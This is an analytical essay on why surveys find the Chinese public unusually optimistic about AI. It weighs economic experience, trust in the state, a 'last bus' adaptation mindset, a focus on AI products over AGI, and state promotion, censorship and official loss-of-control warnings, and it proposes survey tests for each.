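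Trust in government regulation may explain some of this optimism. Several Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys or educational tools because they believed the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful. The government has in fact ordered companies to block politically sensitive content and to stop users from becoming dependent on AI companions.

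Comparisons between countries also suggest a link between optimism about AI and trust in government. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, with trust at 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia. Singapore had the highest trust of all, at 81%, but only 47% of Singaporeans in the Melbourne study thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 22 points below China. Singapore is rich, so its result fits the economic explanation better than the trust explanation. No figure has been published for how much Chinese people trust their government to regulate AI, so the trust explanation can't be tested directly for China.

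People in China also don't always act as though they rely on the state's judgement. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies' offices for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's own device, even though the authorities had warned several times about its security. They may have assumed that officials would have banned anything truly dangerous, or they may just have wanted the product.

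Even strong confidence of this kind may be limited to familiar harms. A parent who has seen the government censor chatbots has evidence that it can control what a company sells, but little evidence about whether it could stop a system acting against its developers' wishes. The parent may never have considered that question.

### Adapting to a change that seems unavoidable

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in the Asterisk essay that much of what looks like enthusiasm in China is adaptation to a change people believe they cannot stop. Qian traces this habit of adapting to the 1990s, when market competition left many state enterprises losing money. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an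 industrial district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, employers laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers. Many lost much more than a wage, because their state work units had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, in the south, grew almost eightfold in ten years. When some people were getting rich while others lost everything, it was easy to believe that those who failed had not tried hard enough, and official language about self-improvement encouraged this view. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Qian thinks it has since spread well beyond the northeast. Around 2000 people feared missing out on learning English, and in the late 2010s on learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for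 basic courses in AI.

If Qian is right, a person who agrees that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean only that ignoring it is too risky. Many people in China would similarly call learning English beneficial even if they rarely used it. Respondents may also be thinking of the nation's benefit instead of their own. Qian quotes the economist Nie Huihua, who compared the 1998 reforms to major surgery that the patient would have died without. Someone who sees AI the same way could call it beneficial while expecting to be among those it hurts.

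Several results fit this account. Most Chinese respondents told Ipsos that they used AI tools without always trusting them, and skilled users in the Tencent and Fudan survey were more anxious and more confident than beginners. Chinese institutions seem to feel the same pressure. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes the Peking University economist Wang Yong as saying that some local governments see continued investment in traditional industries as a sign of being out of date. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little relevance to the AI industry, said the region "cannot be absent" from the field.

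Other results fit Qian's argument poorly. People who adopt AI out of fear should be nervous about it, but only 40% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents said they were, and worry in the Melbourne study was lower in China than in any of the other 46 countries. The Chinese layoffs can't explain why Indonesians, who did not go through them, are about as excited about AI. The argument is also hard to test, because a supporter can treat both worry and enthusiasm as evidence of fear. Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who prospered in the 1990s.

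One reader of the essay on Asterisk's newsletter objected that no single mindset could describe so large a country, and that the fear of being left behind was mainly found in particular groups, such as highly educated people whose work AI had already made more productive. If so, Qian's account might not describe China as a whole, but it could still help explain the polls, because online panels overrepresent educated AI users.

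### Useful products instead of superintelligence

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in its podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (23 June 2026) that people in China were "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". "Pilled" is internet slang for firmly convinced of an idea. Chan meant that China sees AI as a powerful technology and wants to use it in factories, schools, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, much as it earlier spread computers and the internet. American companies, by contrast, are racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan added that some founders of Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI, but that it isn't the overriding goal for most of them.

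Chan was answering a question about the two countries' strategies and goals, not about opinion polls. Others, including the article on 凤凰网, turned the phrase into an explanation of public attitudes by putting it next to survey results. Using it that way requires assuming that people judge AI by the products their country's companies sell them.

Some evidence supports that assumption. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots that let patients avoid queuing, and assistants inside map and shopping apps. Most of the leading Chinese models are free to use. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that consumers could feel the benefits while dangers such as unemployment still seemed remote. His point about unemployment conflicts with the Ipsos finding that half of Chinese workers expected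 AI to replace their job within five years.

Useful products don't always make people more excited about AI, though. In a SurveyMonkey poll cited by 凤凰网, the share of Americans who used AI at least weekly rose from 30% to 38% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Over about the same period, the share excited by AI products fell from 38% to 33% in the Ipsos surveys. Americans may find the products less helpful, or they may blame AI for other things, such as the cost of data centres.

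The idea of superhuman AI is not foreign to people in China either. Half of the students in Corvino and Li's survey thought that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Chan's distinction may, however, explain why answers depend so much on what the question is about. If people normally think of AI as a set of products, few should see a threat to humanity in "AI", but many more should see one when asked to imagine a machine that surpasses them. That would help to explain why Zeng and Sun's participants, who were asked about strong AI, saw a threat much more often than the students did, though the two surveys also recruited very different people.

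### Promotion, censorship and official warnings

People's opinions of AI also depend on what they hear about it. The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of growth and a remedy for problems such as an ageing workforce, and Xi Jinping has told the industry to put practical applications first. The New York Times suggests that officials "may also be silencing" pessimists, and cites the removal of posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles. China also bans independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. This ban can lower worry even if articles about AI are not censored, because it removes organisations that would otherwise publicise workers' complaints.

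The authorities have a reason to manage how AI is discussed. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan reports on small surveys that asked influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by level of concern. The effect on jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and had risen sharply by early 2026. Sheehan adds that the Party is concerned about the public's worry. But state promotion of AI does not always persuade people. In January 2026, state media remade a well-loved 1999 pop song about the promise of Windows 98 into a song about robots. According to Asterisk, the remake was not a hit, and listeners kept returning to the original to lament that such optimism would never come back.

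Warnings about catastrophe seem to circulate fairly freely in China. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Frontiers reports that the next day, the influential WeChat account AI Era told its readers that humanity was about to gain enormous power, which hung over it like a sword of Damocles. The account was sympathetic to Amodei, even though he is well known for supporting American limits on chip exports to China. In February, People's Daily (2026) printed in Chinese Zeng Yi's warnings about superintelligence, so they were not only for foreign readers.

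Censors may be removing news of specific AI failures but leaving up general warnings. If they usually do this, it would reduce everyday worry about AI more than belief in a possible catastrophe. The evidence is thin, consisting of one type of deleted post and a few articles that survived.

Chinese leaders have also warned about AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay that discussed threats from AI to human survival.

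MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. Xi implied that a loss of control is possible, but gave no idea how likely or severe it might be. Much of the speech promotes AI, and Xi assured the audience that China was already making it "safe, secure and controllable". A listener could easily have come away more confident that the authorities had the risk under control.

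These two statements cannot have influenced most of the surveys. Ipsos finished its 2026 interviews on 3 April, more than three months before Xi's speech, and the Melbourne researchers finished theirs in January 2025. Some other warnings came early enough. MIRI's list includes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in Davos in January 2025 that AI could become a "Pandora's box". But Zhang and Ding were speaking to foreign diplomats and executives, and it is unclear how many people in China heard them. In the Melbourne study, average worry in China fell slightly between late 2022 and the end of 2024, so if warnings like Zhang's made the public more worried, something else outweighed that effect.

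### Which explanations leave room for fear of catastrophe

| Explanation | What it implies about concern over catastrophe | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic experience | Nothing directly, since people can expect growth and still fear a disaster | Whether people in regions that prospered are more favourable than people in regions that declined |
| Confidence in the state | Low concern about the outcome, even if people think the technology is dangerous | A question about what would happen if the government did not intervene |
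| Adaptation to unavoidable change | Compatible with high concern that people see no use in acting on | A question about whether people would stop or slow AI if they could |
| AI as useful products | Low concern about present AI, and perhaps high concern about superintelligence | Randomly assigned questions about "AI products" and about machines that surpass humans |
| Promotion and censorship | Concern that is low because people have not heard the case for it, or higher than they admit | An experiment that shows some respondents a warning |

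Chan's distinction comes closest to implying that people in China are unconcerned about catastrophe, but only for as long as they think of AI as a set of products. Confidence in the state is harder to interpret, because it can hide very different views of the technology. Suppose that one respondent puts the chance of a dangerous AI system at 2% and the chance that the authorities would fail to stop it at 50%. Another puts the first chance at 20% and the second at 5%. The overall chance of disaster is the same for both:

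0.02 × 0.50 = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%.

Two respondents could give the same low estimate of the overall risk from AI but differ on what would happen if the authorities did nothing, with one putting the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. The second respondent takes the danger seriously but trusts the government to handle it, and could become alarmed very quickly if that trust were lost.

Regional data could help separate Qian's argument from the economic one. If people favour AI because they have had good experiences of growth, it should be more popular in the Pearl River Delta than in the northeast. If Qian is right, people in the northeast might be just as willing to adopt AI but more likely to say they had no choice. The difference could be small, since Qian thinks the "last bus" mentality is now national. A survey would also have to ask where respondents grew up, because so many people have left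 the northeast.

If Ipsos repeats its questions in spring 2027, the results could provide a rough test of whether the official warnings have affected public opinion. A jump in Chinese nervousness could reflect Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay, but it could also reflect growing fear for jobs. For a clearer answer, researchers could run an experiment in which they show one random group the passage of Xi's speech about loss of control and another the passage about economic growth, then ask both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If the first group gave much higher estimates, this would suggest that low concern depends partly on which official message people have heard most often.
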